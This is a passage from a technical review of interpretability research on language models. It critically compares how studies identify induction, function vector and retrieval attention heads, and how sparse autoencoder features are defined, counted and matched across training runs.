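An induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text mentions Marie Curie and later says "Marie", the head attends to "Curie" and copies it. Elhage et al. described such heads in 2021, and Olsson et al. (2022) proposed them as one explanation for in-context learning.

The other explanation involves function vector heads. Todd et al. (2024) and Hendel et al. (2023) found that some heads carry a compact vector representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". When researchers add this vector to the hidden states of a model whose prompt contains no useful examples, the model often performs the task.

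In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt measured both kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For the induction score, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. They then added up the attention from each repeated token to the successor of its first occurrence,

$$S_I(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a^{h}_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}},$$

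where $r_i$ is a token in the first copy, $r'_i$ is its repetition and $a^h$ is the attention weight of head $h$. They divided by the total attention to get a value between 0 and 1, and averaged over 1,000 sequences. Random tokens are useful here because knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help to predict them. The rule has a small loophole, since the right token is always exactly 49 positions back. A head that attended to that distance regardless of content would get a perfect score. Such a head seems unlikely, and varying the sequence length would expose it.

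The function vector score requires an intervention. For each task $t$, the researchers average the head's output over normal prompts with 10 examples each, and call the result $\bar{a}^t$. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and the task is hard to recognise. Finally, they replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with the average and measure how much the correct answer $y$ gains:

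$$S_{FV}(h) = f(\tilde{p} \mid h := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y],$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's probability for $y$. If the replacement raises this probability from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. The final score is an average over many tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

A head gets a high induction score for where it attends in meaningless text, whether or not it affects any answer. It gets a high function vector score only if its output helps the model answer correctly in tasks with examples in the prompt. This gives function vector heads an advantage in any comparison of which heads matter for such tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by scoring heads on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on 19 others, but both sets contain the same general kind of task.

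### Overlap and ablation

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. They concluded that induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct.

The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lists are short. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has about 20, and two random lists of that length would share no heads about two times in three. Pythia 70M has only 48 heads, so each list contains a single head. In most models, the function vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the induction heads rank about as high in function vector scores, so a rule that took the top 10% would probably put many heads on both lists.

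This correlation makes ablation results harder to interpret. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction or function vector scores, replacing their outputs with averages, accuracy fell on tasks with examples in the prompt. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more, but the difference shrank as they removed up to 20% of all heads, partly because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

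They therefore repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Zeroing heads or swapping in the output of another head gave similar results.

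The exclusion doesn't fully separate the two types of head. A function vector head at the 93rd percentile of induction scores stays in the function vector group, although it may do a fair amount of induction. But the asymmetry is hard to explain if induction is what matters, since removing the heads with the highest induction scores had little effect when the top function vector heads were left in place.

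### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson et al. had come to a different conclusion, and the definition of a head is only part of the reason. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference and write it so that higher values are better:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500},$$

where $L_k$ is the prediction loss at token $k$. They computed it on 10,000 ordinary texts. Few-shot accuracy, their own main measure, is the share of correct answers after 10 examples of a task.

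Induction heads help a model reuse names and phrases from earlier in the text, which can improve its token-loss difference. But in a task such as giving opposites, the right answer may not appear in the prompt, so the model can't copy it. The ablation results fit this explanation. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more.

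Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with earlier work to the measure of in-context learning, the uncontrolled correlation between induction and function vector scores, and the small size of the models in earlier studies. They consider the measure the most important. Their results support this fairly well, because with the same groups of heads in the same models, changing only the measure changes which group has the larger effect. Model size also matters, since removing either induction or function vector heads had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy in Pythia 70M.

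In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many eventual function vector heads have high induction scores early in training, which then fall as their function vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism, but this doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. However, removing function vector heads without strong induction scores still hurts accuracy, which counts against this explanation. Either way, a head's label at one checkpoint can be out of date at the next.

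### Whether a high induction score shows that a head matters

If the induction score measured importance, training that raised it should make the high-scoring heads more important. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by training models of three sizes on natural text, with or without added copying examples. Each example was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again, which closely resembles the input used to compute the induction score. At first, about half of the natural texts came with such an example, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

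In the two smaller models, practice made induction heads appear in earlier layers without improving few-shot accuracy. The largest model is a poor test of the idea, because the version trained only on natural text had the stronger early induction heads. That version also did better on simple few-shot tasks, such as picking the next item in a series. The table shows how accuracy on these tasks changed after ablation, relative to the intact model.

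| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With practice: induction heads removed | With practice: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz point out that removing induction heads did the most damage in the models without practice. This is true of the raw changes, but at 0.5 billion parameters the order reverses when removing random heads is the baseline. The gap between removing induction heads and removing random ones is 10.4 points without practice and 14.1 with it. The 17% improvement from removing random heads also suggests a lot of noise. The experiment supports the conclusion that a higher induction score need not bring better performance, but it gives much less support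 to the claim that natural text produces more important induction heads.

The "top 2%" in this study also differs from Yin and Steinhardt's. Sabry and Belz applied it within each layer of 12 to 24 heads, so 2% is less than one head. Taking one head from every layer amounts to 8% of all heads in the smallest model and 4% in the largest, and includes heads from layers that have no real induction head. The rule also doesn't use function vector scores, so some of the damage could come from heads that score high for both induction and function vectors.

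Induction scores better predict a head's importance when the task resembles what the score measures. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words, repeated one word from the middle of the list, and measured the probability of the word that had originally followed it. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, this probability fell from 4.3% with one induction head removed to 1.4% with 100 removed. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.42% to 0.02% over the same range. Removing random heads usually raised the probability. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was already below 0.1% and hardly changed.

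Bajaj and colleagues also had Llama and Qwen repeat lists of 14 letters after giving them examples of the task. Removing induction heads harmed performance more than removing random heads. This task is also few-shot learning, but it consists entirely of copying. The result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's and suggests that "few-shot accuracy" still covers tasks that depend on different heads.

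The induction scores in this study are puzzling, however. They average between 0.26 and 0.54 over all heads, depending on the model, and vary little between heads, whereas other researchers find a few strong induction heads and many weak ones. The ranking evidently picks out heads that matter for ordered recall, but a cut-off from one of these studies isn't safe to use in the other.

### Retrieval heads under two scores

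The retrieval head has a narrower definition. Wu and colleagues' copy score, with a threshold of 0.1, requires the model to write out its answer. Bayram used a score with the same threshold that takes less compute because it needs only a single pass through the prompt. This score checks where each head's attention peaks at the point where the answer begins. Bayram also used a stricter copy score, based on the attention from each answer token to the hidden sentence.

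Of the heads that at least one of the two scores selects, both select 47% in OLMo-2-7B and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. The two lists are equally long, so each shares 64% of its heads with the other in OLMo and 36% in Qwen.

Bayram compared how strongly retrieval heads and other heads use their queries, judging this by the size of the weights that produce the queries. Within each model, the difference nevertheless had the same sign under both scores. In OLMo it was 0.28 standard deviations with the low-compute score and 0.45 with the strict one. In Qwen it was −0.58 and −0.62.

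Bayram argues that the small overlap makes this agreement more convincing. That is partly right, but the Qwen lists share more than a third of their heads, and those heads alone might determine the sign. A stricter test would compute the difference separately for the heads that only one score selects.

The choice of statistical test affected these comparisons as much as the choice of score. In LLaMA-2-7B, retrieval heads had query weights 0.47 standard deviations larger than those of other heads. Heads in the same layer resemble one another, but an ordinary test treats all 1,024 heads as independent. It gives a p-value of 0.000007, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence. The design effect for clustered data accounts for the resemblance within layers.

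Bayram instead shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" within each layer 10,000 times and compared the real difference with the shuffled ones. If all retrieval heads were in layers where every head has large query weights, the overall difference would be large, but shuffling within layers would hardly change it. The test would then give no reason to think that retrieval heads are special. The p-value rose to 0.43 for LLaMA-2 but was still 0.0003 for Qwen and 0.0001 for OLMo.

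LLaMA-3.1 may have an effect much like Qwen's that Bayram's test wasn't set up to detect. Bayram reports a p-value of 0.9998 and treats it as the absence of an effect. But with no effect, p-values should vary evenly between 0 and 1, and three sets of test texts gave 0.9998, 0.9999 and 0.9997. A value so close to 1 suggests that the real difference was smaller than almost every shuffled one, so retrieval heads may have unusually small query weights for their layers. The correlation within layers is consistent with this, at −0.15 compared with −0.21 in Qwen.

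Bayram then asked which parts of a retrieval head's query the model needs. RoPE encodes token order by rotating the coordinates of queries and keys, some quickly with distance and others slowly. The slow ones can distinguish positions thousands of tokens apart. In OLMo, Bayram zeroed the slowest 32 of 128 coordinates in the 30 strongest retrieval heads, and accuracy on the needle test fell from 1.00 to 0.18. Zeroing 32 random coordinates instead lowered it only to 0.98.

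The same intervention on 30 heads seemed to have almost no effect in some other models, because those 30 were a smaller share of the models' retrieval heads.

| Model | Share of detected retrieval heads patched | Change in accuracy, slow compared with fast coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | −0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | −0.975 |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | −0.005 |
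| Mistral-7B | 62% | −0.225 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | −0.690 |

A researcher who had stopped at 30 heads would have concluded that Mistral doesn't depend on these coordinates. A negative ablation result therefore means little unless one knows how much of the relevant group was ablated, and that share depends on how the group is defined.

The choice of score also reversed a result in Mistral. When Bayram identified retrieval heads with the score that takes less compute, patching half of them lowered accuracy by 0.14, but patching the same number of supposedly unrelated heads reduced it to zero, so the effect seemed to have nothing to do with retrieval heads. Under the strict copy score, patching retrieval heads reduced accuracy to zero and patching other heads did no harm. The first score had apparently missed many of Mistral's retrieval heads and left them in the control group.

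This is good evidence that a poor identification rule can hide a real effect. The exact numbers are less reliable, since most come from one run. When Bayram repeated the comparison of the two scores, accuracy after patching Mistral's control heads was 0.585 under the score that takes less compute, compared with zero in the earlier run.

Bayram finds 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the finished OLMo-2-7B but 300 to 449 in its later pretraining checkpoints, and doesn't explain the difference. The larger counts come from the first stage of pretraining, and the finished model had further training, which could have removed some retrieval heads. But the early checkpoints had only about 100, so the further training would have had to undo the entire increase. The test texts might also have differed, since Bayram lists the text lengths for the other main counts but not for the pretraining run. Scoring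 the last first-stage checkpoint and the finished model on identical texts would show whether the difference comes from the training or the texts.

Using the larger counts, Bayram reports that the number of retrieval heads stays near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens of training and then rises about 3.5-fold in a short time. It drops to 112 at one later checkpoint and then recovers. If many heads score close to 0.1, a small shift in their scores could produce both the rise and the dip. Bayram also says that retrieval heads are absent at the start of training, but the earliest checkpoint, after 84 billion tokens, already has about 100.

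Comparisons between finished models look more stable. LLaMA-3.1-8B had more retrieval heads than LLaMA-2-7B with each of three sets of texts (47 versus 42, 49 versus 36, and 50 versus 33), though the gap varied from 5 to 17.

### Heads that locate and heads that copy

Because the copy score can miss heads that retrieve without copying, *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* scores a head by the attention that the question pays to the relevant passage $d^+$:

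$$s_h(d^+) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in d^+} a^{h}_{i \to j},$$

where $q$ is the set of tokens in the question. The model doesn't need to write an answer. The researchers also replaced the artificial needle test with 70 questions about long chat histories.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 query-focused heads include 8 of the top 32 heads by Wu and colleagues' copy score. When both lists are extended to 64 heads, they share 32. Random lists of these sizes would share 1 and 4 heads on average. Removing the top 32 query-focused heads almost completely destroyed performance on the needle test, while removing the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though the copying heads were identified using that test.

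The researchers had changed both the score and the inputs used to select heads, so they also tried the new score on the old needle test. They then ranked documents by relevance using the selected heads' attention. In Llama, ranking quality on a standard collection of search tasks was 43.4 with copying heads, 46.8 with heads selected by the new score on needle tests, and 47.1 with heads selected by the new score on chat histories, so nearly all of the gain came from the score. For finding the right passages in long chats, the corresponding results were 81.5, 83.4 and 85.6, so the two changes contributed about equally.

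Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, object that a head may pay a lot of attention to the right document and even more to a wrong one. Their score compares the relevant document with distractors $d^-$:

$$C(h) = \frac{e^{s_h(d^+)/t}}{e^{s_h(d^+)/t} + \sum_{d^-} e^{s_h(d^-)/t}},$$

where $t$ controls how much small differences count. Suppose head A gives 0.30 of its attention to the right document and 0.50 to a wrong one, while head B gives 0.10 and 0.01. The query-focused score prefers A. With $t = 0.1$, the contrastive score is 0.12 for A and 0.71 for B.

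When Tran and colleagues scored heads by the simple ratio of attention on the right document to attention on the distractors, ranking quality in Qwen3-4B fell from 52.4 to 18.0. A head that barely attends to the right document can still get a very large ratio if its attention to the distractors is close to zero.

The table shows how many top-ranked heads the three scores share in two models with 1,024 heads each. The first two rows come from Tran and colleagues. In the last row, the top-8 entries come from comparing their published lists, and the top-32 entries are lower bounds calculated from the other rows.

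| Scores | Llama-3.1-8B, top 8 | Mistral-7B, top 8 | Llama-3.1-8B, top 32 | Mistral-7B, top 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and copying | 0 | 2 | 16 | 19 |
| Contrastive and query-focused | 3 | 2 | 27 | 25 |
| Query-focused and copying | 1 | 1 | at least 11 | at least 12 |

The top-32 lists share far more than the one head expected by chance, although the top-8 lists make the scores look almost unrelated. Sampling error explains little of the disagreement between the top-8 lists, since two independent samples of 1,000 questions gave contrastive lists with about seven of eight heads in common. The overlap of at least 11 heads in Llama conflicts with the 8 reported in the query-focused study of the same model. At least one of the two lists must therefore have changed with the data or the implementation, even though the scores kept the same names.

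The query-focused and contrastive scores seem to be rival measures of the same property. Both measure attention from the question to the passage, and they agree on about 80% of the top 32 heads, so it makes sense to ask which works better. For ranking documents with Llama, the contrastive heads score 52.1 on average, compared with 51.3 for the query-focused heads. The gap is larger on a task with many near-duplicates, where they score 82.3 and 74.6.

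The copying score seems to measure a different kind of head. It is based on what heads do while the model writes, whereas the other two scores are based on what they do while it reads the question. A model could use one group of heads to locate the passage and another to copy its words. The published layer positions fit this order, with the top 8 contrastive heads at an average layer of 12.8 in Llama and 14.0 in Mistral, compared with 15.9 and 19.3 for copying heads. This division would also explain why removing query-focused heads ruins performance on the needle test, since later heads can't copy a passage that earlier ones failed to find.

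Research on models that read images gives this idea some support. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) couldn't use the copying score, because a chart or photograph contains no words to copy. Instead, they scored heads by their attention from the question to the evidence, minus the attention that remains when the question is just "N/A". This corrects for tokens that attract attention whatever the question, as attention sinks do. Disabling the selected heads only while the model wrote its answer reduced performance much less than disabling them while it read the prompt as well. These heads therefore have much of their effect before the answer begins. Disabling copying heads in the same two ways would show whether they differ.

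Li and colleagues also found that the selected heads change with prompt length. Of the top 5% of heads at 128,000 tokens, 71% were also in the top 5% at 8,000 tokens when the evidence was text, and 60% when it was an image. Disabling the heads found in short prompts reduced accuracy in long prompts to 9.1% for text and zero for images. Disabling the heads found in long prompts reduced accuracy in short prompts to zero. The heads common to both lists may explain all of these drops. The evidence that retrieval depends on a small group of heads is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular list of those heads.

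### When heads in two models are the same

When researchers say that two models both have induction heads or retrieval heads, they assume some way of matching heads across models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five kinds of correspondence. Components may do the same job, appear at similar points in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar structures in the weights. Trott studied heads that attend to the preceding token in Pythia models trained from different random starting points. These heads developed at very consistent times in training, but their positions were less consistent.

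Matching heads by exact position makes sense only when one model was trained from the other. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B, a version trained further on images, and found that 46 of the 58 top retrieval heads for text were in the same positions. In Gemma3-12B, 34 of 39 stayed the same after training to follow instructions. Head numbers are arbitrary in models trained separately, so only the approximate depth of their heads can be compared.

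Comparing when heads develop is useful for models with public checkpoints. All seven Pythia models in Yin and Steinhardt's study developed induction heads well before function vector heads. But these models were trained on the same texts in the same order, so their agreement is weak evidence about models trained on other data.

Most comparisons match heads by function, which means the heads pass the same test in both models, so any ambiguity in the test carries over to the comparison. Bayram's low-compute score seems to find most of the relevant heads in OLMo but miss many in Mistral, so "retrieval head" may describe one group better than the other. Heads with the same label can also differ in importance between models. In Pythia 70M, induction heads matter about as much as function vector heads for few-shot accuracy, but in Pythia 6.9B, removing them reduces accuracy hardly more than removing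 random heads.

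## Features: what sparse autoencoders find and when two features are the same

Unlike attention heads and neurons, which exist before anyone measures them, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features exist only once someone trains an SAE. The rule for identifying a feature must therefore include the training settings. Deciding whether two training runs found the same feature requires a further rule.

### What the word refers to

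"Feature" has at least five meanings in interpretability research, and the number of features in a model depends heavily on which one is used. Layer 8 of GPT-2 small is a convenient example because Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs of different sizes on its 768-dimensional hidden states for *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

| Meaning of "feature" | Number in layer 8 of GPT-2 small |
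|---|---|
| A neuron, or single coordinate | 768 |
| A direction that represents something | Unknown, possibly far more than 768 |
| A subspace of one or more dimensions | Unknown |
| An entry in an SAE dictionary | 768 to 98,304, as the researcher chooses |
| A node in a circuit for one prompt | At most about 44 per token, on average |

The architecture fixes the first number but does not limit the second, because superposition requires only that the directions be nearly at right angles. Joshi and colleagues prefer the third meaning and treat whether people can interpret a given subspace as an empirical question. One subspace can correspond to several dictionary entries. For example, a cluster of SAE features in GPT-2 together traces a circle for the days of the week, which no single direction can do.

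The last row is small because circuit researchers usually include only the features active on the prompt. When the dictionary grew 128-fold, the average number of active features per token rose only from 35 to 44. The count of 98,304 features in this layer therefore depends more on the researcher's settings than on GPT-2.

### What the training objective rewards

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state $x$ from those activations:

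$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each feature has two directions. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which inputs activate it, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Some SAEs have an auxiliary term in the training objective, besides the reconstruction error and the penalty on activity, that revives features that have stopped activating. The function $\sigma$ differs between designs. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive value and relies on the penalty to make most of them zero. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

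This objective doesn't measure whether the model uses a feature. Leask and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with room for nine can learn every combination and use just one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both have activation 1, the usual penalty on total activation is 2 for the separate features and 1.41 for the combined one. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the combined feature gives a lower loss, even though separate colour and shape features describe the network more simply.

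### Dictionary size, splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad feature often breaks into narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken et al. (2023), in which a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they added single features from an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counted it twice. For example, the larger SAE had a feature for "make sure", and the nearest features in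 the smaller one had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 on inputs without this feature and 3.29 on inputs with it, a much bigger increase than in the larger SAE.

Testing every combination would have taken too much compute, so they sorted features by cosine similarity instead. They counted a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was at most 0.7 in GPT-2, or 0.4 in Gemma 2 2B. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in GPT-2 were new. The thresholds suit their purpose, at least in GPT-2, where features below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. But because the thresholds differ, the share of new features can't be compared between the models.

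"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are indivisible by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. This is good evidence that many features have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence about which parts are basic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and one with a different dictionary size or sparsity level might well divide the Einstein feature differently.

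A related problem, absorption, makes a general feature fail on particular cases. Chanin et al. (2024) described a feature for words starting with L that doesn't activate on "lion" because a more specific feature activates instead. As with the blue square, if the hidden state for "lion" is $a_{\text{L}} + a_{\text{lion}}$, an SAE can learn the sum as one direction and represent it with one active feature rather than two. The L feature then seems to detect words starting with L but miss some of them for no clear reason.

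In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) examined a similar case. They trained SAEs on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and looked for a feature that detects words starting with "a". The table shows what share of words with each two-letter beginning activated the best candidate in Google's gemini-embedding-2.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
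|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" handled most of those words. A researcher with only that SAE would conclude that the model has no general feature for an initial "a", but would conclude the opposite from either of the other SAEs.

### The sparsity level

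Peng and colleagues varied both dictionary size and the number of active features in that comparison, allowing 32 active features in the two smaller SAEs and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. They infer that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. An SAE that can use only one feature for an input that combines two has to learn the combination as a single feature.

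Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) claim that, in general, an SAE with the wrong sparsity level learns wrong features. According to Peng and colleagues' account of this line of work, the learned directions then correlate with one another, and researchers can tune the sparsity level to make them as close to orthogonal as possible. This advice is useful if the model has a correct number of active features. Researchers know that number for synthetic data because they set it, but nobody knows it for a language model, where it could easily vary from one token to the next.

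### Active, dead and dense features

Even when the dictionary is fixed, researchers need a cut-off to say when a feature is active. In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active if its value is above zero. In a TopK SAE, it must also be among the k largest, so it can become inactive just because another feature became stronger. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested how often this matters by removing one feature and examining the SAE in the next layer. In five pairs of public TopK SAEs, the removal changed which features were active in 74% to 89% of cases, and features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations. In a comparable ReLU pair, they accounted for 5%, because a feature that crosses zero changes only slightly. A report that one feature "turns on" another is therefore much more sensitive to the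 cut-off in a TopK SAE than in a ReLU SAE.

Peng and colleagues use two further definitions of "active". To measure how common features are, they count only activations above the median of all positive activations in the SAE, which removes at least half of them. To find hierarchies such as food, potatoes and hash browns, they require an activation above 0.05. Pairs of parent and child features also had to pass cut-offs for the number of shared examples and for how often each feature occurs with the other. They found 114,762 such pairs, but changing any of these cut-offs would change the total.

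A dead feature is one that no longer activates. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as dead after more than 20 consecutive training batches without activity. Each batch has 8,192 tokens, so the window is about 164,000 tokens. A feature that activates at random on one token in 100,000 has roughly a 20% chance of staying inactive for the whole window. For one token in a million, the chance is about 85%. The rule can therefore misclassify rare features as dead. It also affects what the SAE learns, because an auxiliary loss term pushes features counted as dead to represent something else.

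Dense features are active on a large share of inputs, but a fixed threshold for "large", such as 10% of texts, is stricter for some SAEs than for others. In Peng and colleagues' smallest SAE, which has 512 features and at most 32 active on any text, the average feature is active on up to about 6% of texts. In their largest SAE, the average is at most 0.1%. The 10% threshold is less than twice the maximum average in the smallest SAE and about 100 times the maximum average in the largest, so a lower count of dense features in the largest SAE would reveal little about the model.

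### How much the random seed changes

SAE training starts from random weights, and the loss has many local minima. Researchers at first thought this made little difference. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for instance, compared two seeds at several layers and sparsity levels and concluded that training was robust to the choice of seed.

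Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, came to a different conclusion. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, using different random seeds but identical data in identical order. They then matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared in Pythia, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had 131,000 features. When they trained Pythia SAEs with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

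Many of the unshared features have clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but its match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A convincing description is therefore no evidence that a second run would find the feature.

The conflict with earlier work comes largely from differences between the SAEs used. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows and as more features are allowed to be active at once, and rises with longer training. ReLU SAEs also overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier reports of over 90% overlap in GPT-2 used small ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, which may explain part of the agreement others had found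 between its layers.

Peng and colleagues' results let us compare the effects of seed and sparsity level. The table gives the share of features in their Gemini SAEs that had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

| Dictionary size | After a change of seed | After a change in the number of active features |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 76% (32 to 128) |
| 4,096 | 87% | 72% (32 to 128) |
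| 32,768 | 54% | 50% (64 to 128) |

In the smaller dictionaries, changing the sparsity level replaces clearly more features than changing the seed does. Papers that report agreement across seeds at a single sparsity level may therefore omit the larger source of variation.

### Rules for calling two features the same

The figures for seeds all use a cosine of 0.7 as the cut-off. Chance can't produce such matches, since the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. But 0.7 is still lenient, because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Two features can both match a third and still be almost orthogonal to each other. If A and C each have a cosine of 0.7 with B, the angle between A and C can be as large as 91 degrees.

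Some changes to the matching rule make little difference. The rule can give every feature its own partner, as Paulo and Belrose did, or let several features share one. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both in SAEs of equal size and got nearly the same matches, with an overlap of 98%. The choice matters more when the sizes differ. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) compared dictionaries of 2,048 and 8,192 features in a model that writes chemical formulas. In early layers, features had a mean cosine similarity above 0.92 with their closest match in the other dictionary, which the researchers took as evidence that the features were not artefacts of a single run. That is a fair reading for early layers, but one-to-one matching would have left at least three quarters of the larger dictionary without a partner.

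Another rule matches features by the correlation between their activations, again with a cut-off of 0.7. By this rule, 60% of the features in Peng and colleagues' Gemini SAE of size 4,096 had a counterpart in every larger SAE, compared with 73% when features were matched by direction. For a second embedding model, from Nvidia, the figures were 66% and 69%.

The most demanding rule asks whether removing either feature changes the model's output in the same way. A second study by the same author as the work on margins, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applied it to DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li paired features across seeds by decoder direction, removed each feature and its partner in turn, and computed

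$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the change in output from removing the first feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its partner. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A partner whose effect has the right direction but only half the size just passes. Each row of the table covers 2,560 pairs.

| Model and layer | Encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 | Same effect on the output |
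|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 79% | 70% |

The stricter rule lowers the share by 8 to 11 percentage points but doesn't change the order of the settings. The share varies far more between settings than between the two rules. Changing the tolerance has a similar effect. With a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0.25, the first row would be 7.5% and the last 61%. With a tolerance of 0.5, they would be 16.3% and 75%.

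For any particular pair, though, a cosine of 0.7 is poor evidence. In the first row, 41% of the pairs above 0.7 fail the output test. Li gives a formula that helps explain why. In the layer where the features act, before the rest of the model processes the change, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ measures how similar the two features' activations are across image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their sizes. Whatever the value of $r$, this can't be less than $1 - c^2\rho^2$. A pair with $c = 0.7$ thus has an error of at least 0.51, even if both features are active on exactly the same patches. To get down to 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. When Li fitted cosine thresholds to the output test on separate data, the decoder threshold came out at 0.96, and the resulting rule was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs.

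No threshold on decoder direction alone is enough to show that two features are the same. Li also made copies of the SAEs in which every feature kept its decoder direction but was given another feature's encoder row. All 640 of these pairs had a decoder cosine of 1, and none passed the output test. These results come from image-model SAEs that use a ReLU and a penalty on activity, so the value of 0.96 may not carry over to language models. The bound from the formula doesn't depend on the kind of model.

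### Stable features and reproducible subspaces

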